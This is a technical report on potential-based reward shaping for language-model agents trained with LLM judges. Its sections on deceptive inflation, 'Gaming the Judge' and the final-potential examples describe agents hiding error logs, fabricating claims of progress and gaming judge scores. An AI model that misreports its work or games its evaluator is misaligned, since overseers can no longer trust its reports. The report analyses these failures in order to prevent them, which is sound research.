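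The agent can't be sure of its stage because its sensors are sometimes wrong. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both where there is coffee and where there is none, and it goes off on the agent's first move. Only 2 of the 108 squares have coffee, so false alarms are fairly common compared with true ones. Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.65 that there is coffee, and the agent's belief over the four stages is then 0.3486, 0.6513, 0.0001 and 0.

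Parac and colleagues set the potential of a stage to the number of stages minus the smallest number of transitions needed to reach success. "No coffee yet" and "coffee collected" both get 4 − 1 = 3, because the coffee and the office may be in the same square, which would take the agent straight from the first stage to success. "Success" gets 4, and "failure" gets a very large negative number. The potential of a belief is the average over the stages, as in Eck and colleagues' formula. In their worked example, γ is 0.9 and the agent goes from certainty that it has no coffee to even odds between "coffee collected" and "success". The shaping reward is

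0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) − 3 = 0.15.

By the same formula, the coffee sensor's alarm earns about 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.30. An agent that stood still and learned nothing would earn the same, because the first two stages have equal potentials. The choice of φ matters as much for guidance as the quality of the belief does.

The state does not determine the score, because two agents that both hold coffee can have had different sensor readings. The formula also gives "success" a potential of 4, which the trainer has to replace with zero when the episode ends; otherwise policy invariance is not guaranteed. On the coffee task, agents with shaping learned faster and reached about the same final performance as agents without it.

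Parac and colleagues also compute the task reward from the belief, as the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure. Errors in this reward do not cancel, because nothing later subtracts the final probability. With several noisy sensors, small chances of a false alarm can add up over a long episode until the believed probability of success is high enough to end the episode, even though the agent has delivered nothing. In a shaping reward with a final potential of zero, the same drift would add nothing to the episode's total.

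### A judge with a mistaken prior

A judge's initial belief can also be wrong. Suppose the judge starts with a probability of 0.8 that the code is already fine, because it assumes most bug reports are mistaken, when in fact the bug is always present. It updates correctly from there, halving the remaining probability of a bug after each repair. Its score is the probability it assigns to the bug being fixed, γ is 0.9, and the final potential is zero.

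| Repairs before submitting | Judge's probability | True probability | Shaping reward for the last repair | Expected task return | Expected shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | none | 0 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.61 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | −0.07 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.94 | −0.09 | 0.62 | −0.18 |

The judge greatly overestimates every plan, but its error lowers all the returns by the same 0.80, so three repairs are still best. Its first score is always 0.8, and each later score is a fixed function of the transcript.

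The mistake does make the rewards less helpful to a learner. A judge with the right prior gives 0.45 for the first repair and positive rewards for the next two. This judge gives almost nothing for the first and negative rewards for the other two, though all three are worth making. A planner with a short horizon can also choose a worse plan. If the one-step planner uses the true odds but takes its end term from this judge, it makes a fourth repair before submitting and earns 0.62 instead of 0.64.

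The prior can be arbitrarily wrong, provided it does not depend on the policy. The judge doesn't need to follow Bayes' theorem either. A language model can give a transcript a rough score of "70% done" without computing an explicit belief, and the score still cancels.

### A judge that sees less than the agent

An agent often has information that the judge doesn't. For instance, Mohammadi's judge scored customer-service replies without seeing the refund that the agent had actually paid. If such a judge supplies the reward itself, the agent can get a higher reward by exploiting what the judge doesn't see.

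*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem for human evaluators whose preferences are used to train an agent. In the paper's model, the agent sees the full state, but the evaluator sees only a series of observations. The evaluator uses them to form a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the episode with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard training on these preferences maximises how good the episodes look to the evaluator.

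In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. When the log contains nothing about a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator considers hiding unlikely enough, the agent learns to hide its errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a suspicious evaluator assumes the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce long logs that the user would rather not have.

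Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification, and define both by comparing a policy with a truly optimal one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes the evaluator overestimate its return by more and looks better as a result. It shows overjustification if it makes the evaluator underestimate its return by less but earns a lower true return. They prove that when the state fully determines the observations, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of the two, compared with any truly optimal policy that does not look best.

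The same evaluator would create neither incentive if its scores were used only as potentials. Suppose an installation has failed, γ is 0.9, and the judge's score starts at 0.3. The score falls to 0.1 if the error is visible and rises to 0.6 if it is hidden. The agent then ends the episode.

| | Shaping reward for the installation | Shaping reward for ending | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible error | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.21 | −0.1 | −0.30 |
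| hidden error | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 | −0.6 | −0.30 |

If the trainer instead used the judge's score as the reward, hiding the error would bring six times as much reward. With potential shaping, the long logs may also raise the judge's score for a while, but the agent later loses whatever they added, and any reduction they cause in the task's own reward remains. Lang and colleagues draw this contrast, noting that potential shaping changes all returns by the same constant, whereas missing information about the return function can leave it unclear which policy is best.

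Knowing the agent's policy also helps a judge evaluate policies but causes a problem when its score is used as a potential. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment would judge policies correctly on average, even without observing anything. If that judge's score were used as a potential, its first value would depend on the policy, which breaks the second of the three conditions.

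Their model leaves out the influence of what the agent tells the evaluator about its own work, which matters for language-model agents. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measures this influence using 800 records of agents working on websites, each with screenshots, actions and reasoning. A language model rewrote only the reasoning. In one case, the user wanted a hotel from March 30 and the agent clicked March 31. The judge noticed the error in the original record, but accepted the run as a success when the rewritten reasoning included the false claim that the agent had selected the correct date.

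The experiment covered nine judge models from 2024 and 2025. Made-up statements of progress had the largest effect, raising the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V judged successful by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident style alone raised it by 5 to 10 points. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which made better use of the screenshots, were among the more robust judges. A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of made-up progress on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. Newer judges may do better, but the result shows that a judge can be given the evidence and still follow the agent's account.

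These pairs of records directly test whether a score depends only on the state. Both records in a pair have the same actions and screenshots, so the website ends in the same state. Yet GPT-4o changed its verdict to success in 42% of the runs it had correctly judged as failures. A score based on those verdicts is therefore not a potential over the true state.

The agent can earn more by describing its work better if the verdict is the reward, but not if the scores are potentials and the final one is zero. *Gaming the Judge* also found that removing the reasoning lowered the share of real successes that judges recognised by up to 13 percentage points. A trainer who uses the judge only for potentials can leave the reasoning in without changing the objective, and so can choose whether to include it based on which option gives better hints.

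### A judge that sees more than the agent

Sometimes the judge has information that the agent lacks. For example, a trainer may run hidden tests on a coding agent's files after every step and use the share of passing tests as the potential. If the tests always give the same result on the same files and the score depends on nothing else, this is a potential over the true state, and it cancels even if the agent never sees it. If the judge combines the test results with its impression of the transcript, the score is no longer a potential over the true state, because the agent's wording can affect it again. It still cancels without the agent seeing it.

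In the coding agent example, suppose a hidden test gives 1 if the bug is fixed and 0 if it is not. A first repair then earns 0.9 if it works and 0 if it fails, which averages 0.45. A second repair earns −0.1 if the bug was already fixed, and otherwise earns 0.9 or 0 with equal probability, so its overall average is 0.18. These averages equal the rewards from the judge with a correct belief. In general, before the next observation arrives, a potential φ on the true state gives the same expected shaping reward as the average of φ under the correct belief.

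From the agent's point of view, the potential after a first repair is now 1 or 0, each with probability ½. But the repair has already worked or failed before the agent picks its next action, so the average deduction is 0.5 whichever action it picks. This satisfies Forbes and colleagues' condition, which concerns averages.

Hidden information can change the problem if the shaping rewards appear in the agent's transcript during the episode. A reward of 0.9 after a repair then reveals that the bug is fixed, and a reward of 0 reveals that it isn't. The agent can repair until it sees 0.9 and then submit, which earns 0.82 on average. Without this signal, no policy can earn more than 0.64 on average.

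The shaping rewards still cancel for each policy, but the agent can now follow policies that the original task did not allow. The best of these relies on a signal that will be missing when the agent works without the hidden tests. To prevent this, the trainer should use the shaping rewards to update the agent but keep them out of anything the agent reads while choosing its actions.

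## What follows from treating the whole transcript as the state?

So far this report has distinguished the transcript from the true state, but much of the work on language-model agents treats the transcript as the state. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training agents to work on software, defines the state as the prompt plus every tool call and output so far. Each turn appends the agent's action and the tool's output to the state.

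When the whole transcript is the state, every judge's score of a transcript is a function of the state, so the 1999 theorem applies to it. But almost any other reward can then be written as a change in potential too, including rewards that ruin the objective. Only the conditions on the final potential and on the size of Φ protect the objective.

### Why the transcript is a Markov state

A language model chooses its next token, a word or piece of a word, based on the text in its context. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the whole context window as the state, because the latest token alone, such as "brown", contains too little of the history.

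When the state is the full transcript, the Markov property holds by construction. The next transcript is the current one plus a new turn, and only the agent's action and the environment's reply are uncertain. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the probability of that reply can depend on the agent's latest output and the history, which contains everything recorded earlier.

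As with beliefs, we average over the hidden part of the environment. After one repair, for example, submitting has an expected reward of ½, though the actual reward is 0 or 1. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) also uses the transcript as the state, but tests on the environment decide the reward, whatever the transcript looks like.

Other papers define the state differently. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a hidden true state and has the agent's policy read the history. *SeeUPO* (2026) uses the environment's state when each step is a complete response. These definitions can describe the same agent with the same rewards, but "a potential on states" means something different under each. The potential may depend on the agent's praise of its own work if the state is the transcript, but not if the state is the repository.

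### Tokens or turns

A trainer can also choose how much text counts as one action. In the token-level version, each token is an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt and all tokens so far, so the chosen token determines the next state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same setup without discounting, and gives a reward only for the token that ends the response.

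In the turn-level version, the agent's whole reply is one action. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define the state before a turn in *Turn-PPO* as the full history plus the latest message from the user or a tool. They argue that this suits agents better than token-level steps, which add one token at a time within a reply but a whole block of tool output between replies. A network that estimates the value of each state has to learn both patterns, and they argue that this pulls its estimates towards an average. Their turn-level method performed better than the token-level one on a simulated shopping site and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

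The token-level and turn-level versions can reward the same behavior. *ArCHer* (2024) constructs a token-level process in which every policy that generates text token by token has the same value as in the turn-level process.

For shaping, the main risk in mixing token-level and turn-level steps is a mismatched discount. A judge usually scores completed turns, and the trainer can add the shaping reward at the token that ends the turn. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel as usual. Suppose instead that γ is 0.99 per token, the potential at the start of a turn is 0.5, and the turn is 200 tokens long. The trainer added this 0.5 at the end of the previous turn but subtracts it only at the end of the current one, when discounting has reduced it to 0.07. The agent keeps 0.43, and it would keep more if the turn were longer. To avoid this, the trainer should treat the turn as one step that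 starts at its first token, with a shaping reward of γ²⁰⁰Φ(next) − Φ(current).

### Any bonus is a change in potential

A transcript only grows, so the same transcript cannot occur twice in an episode. Each transcript also has exactly one predecessor, which is the same text without the latest step. The possible transcripts after a given prompt therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and a single path from it to each transcript.

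Suppose a trainer pays a bonus Fₜ for step t. The bonus can follow any rule, as long as the transcript up to the end of that step determines it. With γ above 0, set Φ₀ = 0 and define

Φₜ = γ⁻ᵗ(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁).

The transcript at step t determines every bonus in this sum, so Φₜ is a function of the transcript. Writing out the next potential and multiplying by γ gives

γΦₜ₊₁ = γ⁻ᵗ(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ + γᵗFₜ) = Φₜ + Fₜ.

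The potential is a running total of the bonuses so far, divided by γ at every step to undo the discounting, so Φₜ₊₁ = (Φₜ + Fₜ)/γ. Rearranging gives Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, which is the form of a potential-based shaping reward.

This works because only one path leads to each transcript. True states can usually be reached by paths with different totals, so the formula would give the same state more than one potential. Klassen's bicycle got a bonus of 3 for every step forward and nothing for a step back. This bonus makes the bicycle go back and forth forever. No potential on positions can produce it, because a step forward and a step back earn 3 but return the bicycle to the same position. If the transcript is the state, though, the bonus is "potential-based". Without discounting, the potential is 3 times the number of forward steps so far.

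Suppose the trainer gives the coding agent a reward of 0.5 for every message that claims success, γ is 0.9, and over three turns the agent claims success twice and then submits.

| Turn | Action | Bonus | Φ before | Φ after | 0.9 × Φ after − Φ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | claim | 0.5 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| 2 | claim | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1.173 | 0.5 |
| 3 | submit | 0 | 1.173 | 1.303 | 0 |

The last column reproduces the bonuses. Their discounted sum is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, which equals 0.9³ × 1.303, the discounted final potential. The agent has earned 0.95 without working on the bug, and it would earn 5 if it made claims forever. The best honest plan, three repairs and a submission, earns 0.64.

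### The two conditions that give the label meaning

When the transcript is the state, any judge's reward can be called "potential-based" until the trainer also specifies the final potential and, for episodes that can go on forever, a bound on Φ.

In episodes that end, the bonuses add up to γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀, so they are harmless if some choice of Φ₀ for each prompt makes the final potential zero on every complete transcript. Such a choice exists exactly when all complete transcripts with the same prompt have the same discounted total of bonuses, C. The trainer can then set Φ₀ to −C, which makes every final potential zero. The bonus for claims fails this test because a transcript with two claims and a submission collects 0.95, while one with an immediate submission collects nothing.

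An episode that never ends has no final potential, so the potential has to be bounded instead. If the agent makes claims forever, its potential after t claims is 5(γ⁻ᵗ − 1), which is 9.3 after 10 claims and about 965 after 50. Discounted back to the start, these potentials approach 5, the amount the agent gains. A bounded potential would shrink to zero when discounted in the same way.

Jenner and colleagues point out the same problem in a much smaller tree, where one endless path runs from 0 through the positive integers and another runs from 0 through the negative ones. There is at most one path between any two numbers, so every reward is a change in some potential, but most rewards make one path better than the other. They prove that when γ is below 1, a bounded reward has the same total on all endless paths from the same start if and only if it is the change in a bounded potential.

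With γ below 1, the bound also forces the potential to be zero when an episode ends. Suppose empty steps follow the last turn, with no further bonuses. Each empty step requires γΦ(next) − Φ(current) = 0, which multiplies the potential by 1/γ, so any nonzero potential would eventually exceed the bound. With γ = 1 this argument fails, because an empty step leaves any potential unchanged.

Without these imaginary steps, a turn limit guarantees that the potential is bounded. If the agent has at most 50 turns and each bonus lies between 0 and 0.5, the potential for γ = 0.9 cannot exceed 965. Most language-model agents have a limited number of turns, so the condition to check for them is the one on the final potential.

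### Proofs that leave out the end of the episode

Some papers on language models cite the 1999 theorem without this condition. Rafailov and colleagues call two token-level reward functions equivalent if they differ by Φ(next) − Φ(current), and say nothing in that definition about the end of the response. By the tree argument, any two reward functions are equivalent in this sense, even one that rewards correct answers and one that rewards wrong ones.

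Rafailov and colleagues' main theorem concerns direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They show that the method's implicit reward for a token is the original reward plus V\*(next) − V\*(current), where V\* is the optimal value of a state. The theorem requires V\* to be zero in all final states, a condition the definition lacks. The implicit rewards for a response therefore add up to its original reward minus the prompt's V\*, which is the same for every response to that prompt.

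Chan and colleagues have a sound method, but their proof doesn't explain why it is sound. They start from a reward model, a network that scores complete responses. Its attention weights indicate how much each token counted in the network's computation. The method gives each token a reward equal to its weight times the final score, in addition to the usual reward at the end. The proof takes the running total of these per-token rewards as the potential and cites the 1999 theorem. But the potential at the end equals the full score, not zero, so the rewards for each response add up to twice its score.

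Because the weights sum to one, the method doubles every response's score. This doesn't change which response is best, so the method preserves the objective. If the weights instead summed to 0.2 for a response with a score of 0.6 and to 0.9 for a response with a score of 0.5, the totals would be 0.72 and 0.95. The worse response would win, even though one could write down the same potential for these weights. Chan and colleagues often replace part of the final reward with the token rewards instead of adding to it. Each response's total reward then equals its score, even if the token rewards replace all of the final reward.

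*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims policy invariance for a potential that scores a model's reasoning up to each point. The score of the bare question is zero, so the shaping rewards for a complete response add up to its final score, and the method computes only that score. But the final score is now part of the objective, so two equally correct responses can earn different rewards, and a policy that was optimal without shaping may no longer be optimal.

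*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* notes that the action-dependent potentials of Harutyunyan and colleagues could express any Markovian reward. Those potentials also failed to preserve the objective. Writing a reward in a particular form does not guarantee that it is safe if every reward can be written in that form.

### Potentials over a whole training history

A potential can use a longer history than one episode's transcript. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the history as every state, action and reward from all episodes since training began. A learning algorithm is then a policy that maps this history to the next action. The best algorithm has the highest expected return over the environments it might face, counting what it loses while exploring.

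In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. Eating there adds 21 to its reward, and crossing to a nearby bush subtracts 5. The bush is a better source of food in 10% of cases, but the caterpillar can find out whether it is better only by going there. Since the history includes what the caterpillar has learned, a potential that depends on the history can be higher after the caterpillar has inspected the bush, even if the caterpillar returns to the weed.

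Theorem 4.2 states that a bonus is guaranteed to keep the optimal learning algorithm optimal if and only if it is potential-based on these histories. A bonus F is potential-based if F = γφ(next) − φ(current) for some real-valued function φ, which need not be bounded. Because full histories also form a tree, every bonus meets this definition. Taken literally, the theorem therefore implies that the bonus for claims is safe. Lidayan and colleagues' own slot-machine experiment contradicts this reading, because a raw bonus there led to a worse learning algorithm.

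The bound on φ is needed in the appendix's proof that potential-based bonuses are safe. The proof takes an infinite sum in which the terms cancel, leaving −φ₀. It omits the term γᴺφ_N, which remains after N steps. This term goes to zero as N grows if φ is bounded and γ is below 1, but otherwise it may not.

The proof of the other direction defines a potential using a reference action that the agent can repeat forever. φ(h) is minus the discounted sum of the bonuses the agent would collect by repeating that action after history h. If the bonuses are bounded, so is φ. For example, if every bonus is between −0.5 and 0.5 and γ = 0.9, φ lies between −5 and 5.

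If waiting is the coding agent's reference action, φ is zero after every history, because waiting earns no bonus. The change in φ when the agent makes a claim is therefore zero, which is 0.5 less than the claim's bonus. The proof then uses an environment in which the reference action earns more than the other action by half this difference. In this example, waiting earns 0.25 and a claim earns 0, with no later choices to make. The agent should wait when there is no bonus, but the bonus raises the claim's reward to 0.5, which makes claiming better than waiting.

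A bounded potential that produces the given bonuses must equal this φ, because its own discounted sum along the repeated action is −φ(h). So the construction shows that a bounded bonus has to be the change in a *bounded* potential. With that word added to the definition, the theorem is compatible with the tree argument. (The written proof places the difference at the agent's first step. If it appears only later, the environment must first lead the agent there.)

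Lidayan and colleagues state a bound for an algorithm that looks only k steps ahead. Shaping can reduce its return by at most 2γᵏ times the largest absolute value of φ over those steps. For γ = 0.9 and potentials between −1 and 1, the reduction is at most about 0.70 when k = 10 and about 0.01 when k = 50.

Theorem 4.2 concerns the return over all of training. The potential can stay above zero when an episode ends, because the first shaping reward of the next episode subtracts it. Lidayan and colleagues prefer this to resetting the potential, since information gathered in one episode can still be useful in the next. But most trainers want a policy that does well in a single episode, and the return from a single episode still includes the final potential.

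Theorem 4.3 covers that case. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, then for any ε above zero, there is a point in training after which any policy that maximises the shaped return has an original return within ε of the best. Over an episode of N steps that begins at training step t, the shaped return is the original return minus φ(h_t) plus γᴺφ(h_{t+N}). Of the two potential terms, only the last depends on the policy. Because the potential is bounded and never falls, it eventually has at most ε left to rise, and from then on the last term can give a policy an advantage of at most ε.

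The highest score the judge has given so far in training qualifies if scores lie between 0 and 1. With the judge that gives 0.9 for a claim, the first claim in training raises this record from 0.3 to 0.9, and later claims leave it there. The judge's ordinary score does not qualify, because it can fall and it resets with each episode. The number of claims made during training never falls, but it has no upper limit, so the agent can keep raising it.

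The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Otherwise the discount on the final potential would again reward finishing early. For episodes of different lengths, Lidayan and colleagues add the shaping rewards for all the missing steps when the episode ends.

### Shortened and summarised transcripts

A long task may not fit in a model's context, so the agent often works from less than the full transcript. *Agent-R1* (2025) represents this as a rule that turns the history into the context for the next step. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent writes a summary when its context is nearly full, then continues from the summary and its most recent turns. The method in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) always keeps the prompt and the latest interaction word for word. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tests a simpler method that condenses old tool outputs but keeps all of the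 agent's reasoning and actions. Mem1, a baseline in *ACM* (2026), keeps only a short state that the agent rewrites at each step.

Different transcripts can now lead to the same context, so the contexts no longer form a tree. They may not be Markov either. Suppose the coding agent's summary is "worked on the bug" whether it has made one repair or two. Submitting is worth ½ after one repair and ¾ after two, but the agent cannot tell how many it has made.

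Shortening the transcript does not by itself let shaping change the objective. An agent that reads a summary follows a policy that ignores part of the transcript, and shaping preserves the ranking of such policies too. The judge can read either the full transcript or the summary, under the same conditions as before.

Shaping can still make learning harder if the value network reads only a summary of the transcript. Suppose two transcripts with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same summary and are equally common. Shaping lowers the value of every action by 0.9 after the first and by 0.3 after the second. The value network can at best subtract the average, 0.6, so it is wrong by 0.3 each time. This adds noise but doesn't favour any action. The trainer can reduce the noise by giving the value network the judge's score or the full transcript during training.

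Better summaries for the agent may not solve this. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a fixed program to update a compact state from the first step, and looks for the information a given agent needs to stay competent. A coding agent can work well without remembering that it once claimed success, but the judge's score may depend on that claim.

Two mistakes when summarising the transcript change the objective. The first is to score the same point twice, before and after the summary. Suppose the transcript scores 0.9 before the agent summarises it, and the summary scores 0.3 because it omits a claim that raised the score. If the trainer adds 0.9 when the agent reaches this point and subtracts only 0.3 when it leaves, an undiscounted agent keeps 0.6. To avoid this, the trainer can keep the old score until the next turn ends, or treat the summary as a step with its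 own shaping reward of 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6.

The second mistake is to restart the shaping after each summary. *CompactionRL* divides a run into segments for doing the task and segments for writing summaries. If a trainer gave every task segment its own final potential of zero, the shaping would subtract each segment's opening score from the agent's reward. If two task segments opened with scores of 0.3 and 0.9, the agent would lose 1.2 in total. If the summary before the second segment scored 0.3 instead of 0.9, the agent would lose only 0.6, so it would gain by writing summaries that make its progress look worse. To avoid this, the trainer should run the shaping continuously from the first segment to the end of the task.

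### Files that persist and judges with other excerpts

The transcript is a valid state only if the environment starts each episode from the same distribution for a given prompt. Files and databases that persist between episodes can violate this condition. If the agent fixes the bug in one episode and nobody restores the repository, the next episode starts with the same prompt but the bug already fixed. Submitting immediately then earns 1 instead of 0, even though the transcript is the same.

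This disturbs learning with or without shaping, because the value of a transcript changes during training. It also changes the task, since the agent's earlier work now affects its later rewards. Shaping doesn't make this worse if the first score depends only on the request, because shaping then lowers the total reward of every episode for that request by the same amount.

If the judge also inspects the files at the start, its first score depends on what earlier episodes left behind. Suppose it gives 0.7 to a tidy repository and 0.2 to a broken one. Shaping then subtracts 0.5 less from an episode that starts with the broken one, so leaving a mess behind inflates a policy's average shaped return. If the trainer updates the agent on each episode separately, the agent gets no credit for this effect. But comparing policies by their average shaped return, or adding up returns across episodes, changes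 the objective. Restoring the files before each episode or basing the first score on the request alone removes the problem.

The judge may read a different excerpt from the agent, such as the last five turns when the agent has a summary of the whole run. The excerpt is still a function of the full transcript, so the score is a potential on transcripts. If the final potential is zero, shaping with this score affects learning but not the objective. The objective does change if the trainer gets separate "before" and "after" scores at every turn and uses a different excerpt for each. The end of one turn is the start of the next, so the same transcript can then have two different scores, which don't cancel.

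## What happens to the judge's last score?

Shaping adds γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀ to the return of an n-step episode. The last score, Φₙ, remains in the return because no later step subtracts it. The agent can change Φₙ but not Φ₀, because its actions affect where the episode ends and what the transcript contains by then.

Discounting shrinks the leftover term γⁿΦₙ in long episodes. But people who train language-model agents often set γ to 1, and then the last score counts in full however long the episode is.

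### One claim against one repair

We return to the coding agent, now with γ = 1. The judge gives 0.9 if the latest message claims success and 0.3 otherwise. Submitting produces no text, so it doesn't change the score.

| Plan | Expected task reward | Last score | Expected return if the trainer keeps the last score | Expected return if the final potential is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repair, submit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
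| claim, submit | 0 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |
| repair twice, submit | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| repair, claim, submit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

If the agent has time for only two actions and the trainer keeps the last score, claiming earns 0.6 and repairing earns 0.5. If the trainer sets the final potential to zero, repairing earns 0.5 more than claiming, the same margin as in the task's own reward.

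With three actions, the agent can combine a repair with a claim. If the last score is kept, one repair and a claim are worth 1.1, while two repairs are worth 0.75. The agent therefore gives up its second repair, and the share of bugs it fixes falls from 75% to 50%. More time doesn't remove the problem, because a claim always adds 0.6 and the last repair adds at most 0.5. The best plan always replaces one repair with a claim.

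### Setting the final potential to zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a smaller example. From a state with potential 0, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0 in a state with potential 1,000, and another ends it with a reward of 100 in a state with potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

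His remedy is to set the potential to zero when an episode stops. The zero applies only at the end of that episode, so another episode that passes through the same state and continues can use the state's ordinary potential.

In his 2010 thesis, Grześ had instead proposed setting the last shaping *reward* to zero. He later pointed out that this only moves the problem back one step. The sum then stops at γⁿ⁻¹Φₙ₋₁ − Φ₀, and the agent can influence Φₙ₋₁ too. In the coding example, the claim earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the submission earns no shaping reward, so the agent keeps the 0.6.

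The same leftover potential can mislead a team of agents. Grześ takes a game in which two agents make two joint moves and end with a reward of 10, 9 or −10. Ending at −10 is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could do better by switching to the route that ends with 9. But if the trainer gives the −10 ending a large enough potential and keeps it, heading there becomes an equilibrium.

### Episodes that run out of steps

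An episode can also end when the agent runs out of steps. Grześ treats this like any other ending, so the potential must be zero there too. A trainer could easily miss this case by writing code that sets the potential to zero only when the agent submits.

Suppose the coding agent has three steps and the trainer makes that mistake. If the agent makes a claim and then lets the time run out, it gets no task reward but keeps 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Making two repairs and submitting earns only 0.45, so the agent does best by never submitting. The same problem arises if a crash or a full context window ends the episode and the trainer keeps the score.

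Some training methods cut a long task into pieces and use a value network to estimate what the agent would have earned after the cut. The potential at the cut should then keep its ordinary value, because the task hasn't ended.

For example, suppose γ is 1, the first score is 0.3, the score at the cut is 0.7, and the agent would go on to earn 0.6 from the task. A value network trained on shaped rewards predicts 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, because the later shaping rewards will subtract 0.7 in total. The estimated return for the whole task is then (0.7 − 0.3) − 0.1 = 0.3, which correctly equals the original 0.6 minus the first score. If the trainer sets the potential at the cut to zero, the estimate is −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4. This estimate subtracts the 0.7 without ever adding it, so the agent gains by making its work look bad just before the cut.

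The final potential should be zero if the learner counts nothing after the transcript stops. If the learner adds an estimate of later shaped rewards, the potential should keep its value.

### The probability of the correct answer

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 apply these ideas to search agents, language models that look up documents over several turns and then answer a factual question. The trainer knows the correct answer and measures the probability a language model assigns to it given the transcript so far. This probability replaces a judge's rating. Useful evidence should raise it, and a misleading document should lower it.

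Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use a frozen copy of the agent for this, which they call the teacher, and replace it with a newer copy from time to time. A question may have several accepted answers, A₁ to A_M. The potential of a transcript S is

Φ(S) = log [p(A₁ | S) + … + p(A_M | S)],

where p(A | S) is the teacher's probability of giving answer A after reading S. The reward for turn k is

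α[Φ(Sₖ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁)],

where Sₖ is the transcript after turn k and α is a positive number that sets the size of the rewards. There is no γ because Xie and colleagues set it to 1.

In its proof, *TIPS* adds up the rewards from turn k to the last turn, n, which gives α[Φ(Sₙ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁)]. It then sets Φ(Sₙ) = 0, which leaves −αΦ(Sₖ₋₁), a term the agent can no longer change at turn k. The theorem applies with that assignment, and the paper's conference abstract calls the method's guidance "policy-invariant".

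The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so setting the last potential to zero gives the answer turn a bonus, which is largest when the evidence is worst. Suppose α is 0.1, the correct answer has a probability of 0.05 at the start, and the agent searches once before it answers.

| Search | Probability after the search | Shaping reward for the search | Shaping reward for the answer turn | Sum |
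|---|---|---|---|---|
| useful | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| useless | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The bonus on the answer turn makes the two sums equal. If the trainer leaves it out, the useful search keeps an advantage of 0.28 on top of any effect it has on the answer.

### Does *TIPS* impose the zero?

The appendix of *TIPS* also assumes a final potential of zero, but it is wrong that subtracting a constant from Φ can always enforce this. Subtracting the same constant from every potential doesn't change the differences between them, so every turn's reward stays the same and the leftover remains. One constant also couldn't bring all the final potentials to zero, because different transcripts end with different ones. The trainer has to overwrite the last potential of each transcript with zero.

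The paper's pseudocode doesn't set the final potential to zero. It scores the prompt, scores the transcript again after each segment, and takes plain differences, so the shaping rewards in each episode would add up to α times the difference between the last potential and the first. This doesn't settle what the experiments did, because the pseudocode is meant to explain how much computation the scoring takes, and it simplifies other details too. For instance, it averages the probabilities of the accepted answers, whereas the definition adds them up. The proof covers a version that sets the final potential to zero, but the paper doesn't establish that its experiments used that version.

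Xie and colleagues also tried a variant that clearly keeps the leftover. It rewards a turn only if the potential rises above its highest value so far in the episode. From turn k onwards, these rewards add up to α(Mₙ − Mₖ₋₁), where Mₜ is the highest potential up to turn t. This sum can affect the ranking of policies because Mₙ depends on what the agent does from turn k onwards. Xie and colleagues argue that it can't, because it depends only on the earlier transcript and Mₙ. Setting Mₙ to zero would fix the variant.

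The researchers trained small open models to search Wikipedia and tested them on seven sets of questions. With Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, the main *TIPS* method gave an exactly correct answer 41.71% of the time on average, compared with 37.28% for PPO, a standard training algorithm, with a reward only for the final answer. The gains were larger on questions that require combining several facts, such as those in HotpotQA, where accuracy rose from 34.46% to 42.95%. Across five models, average accuracy was 7% to 34% higher than with PPO alone, in relative terms. The variant that used the highest value so far reached only 35.20%, below PPO without shaping. Xie and colleagues suspect that it lost useful information by ignoring turns that lowered the potential.

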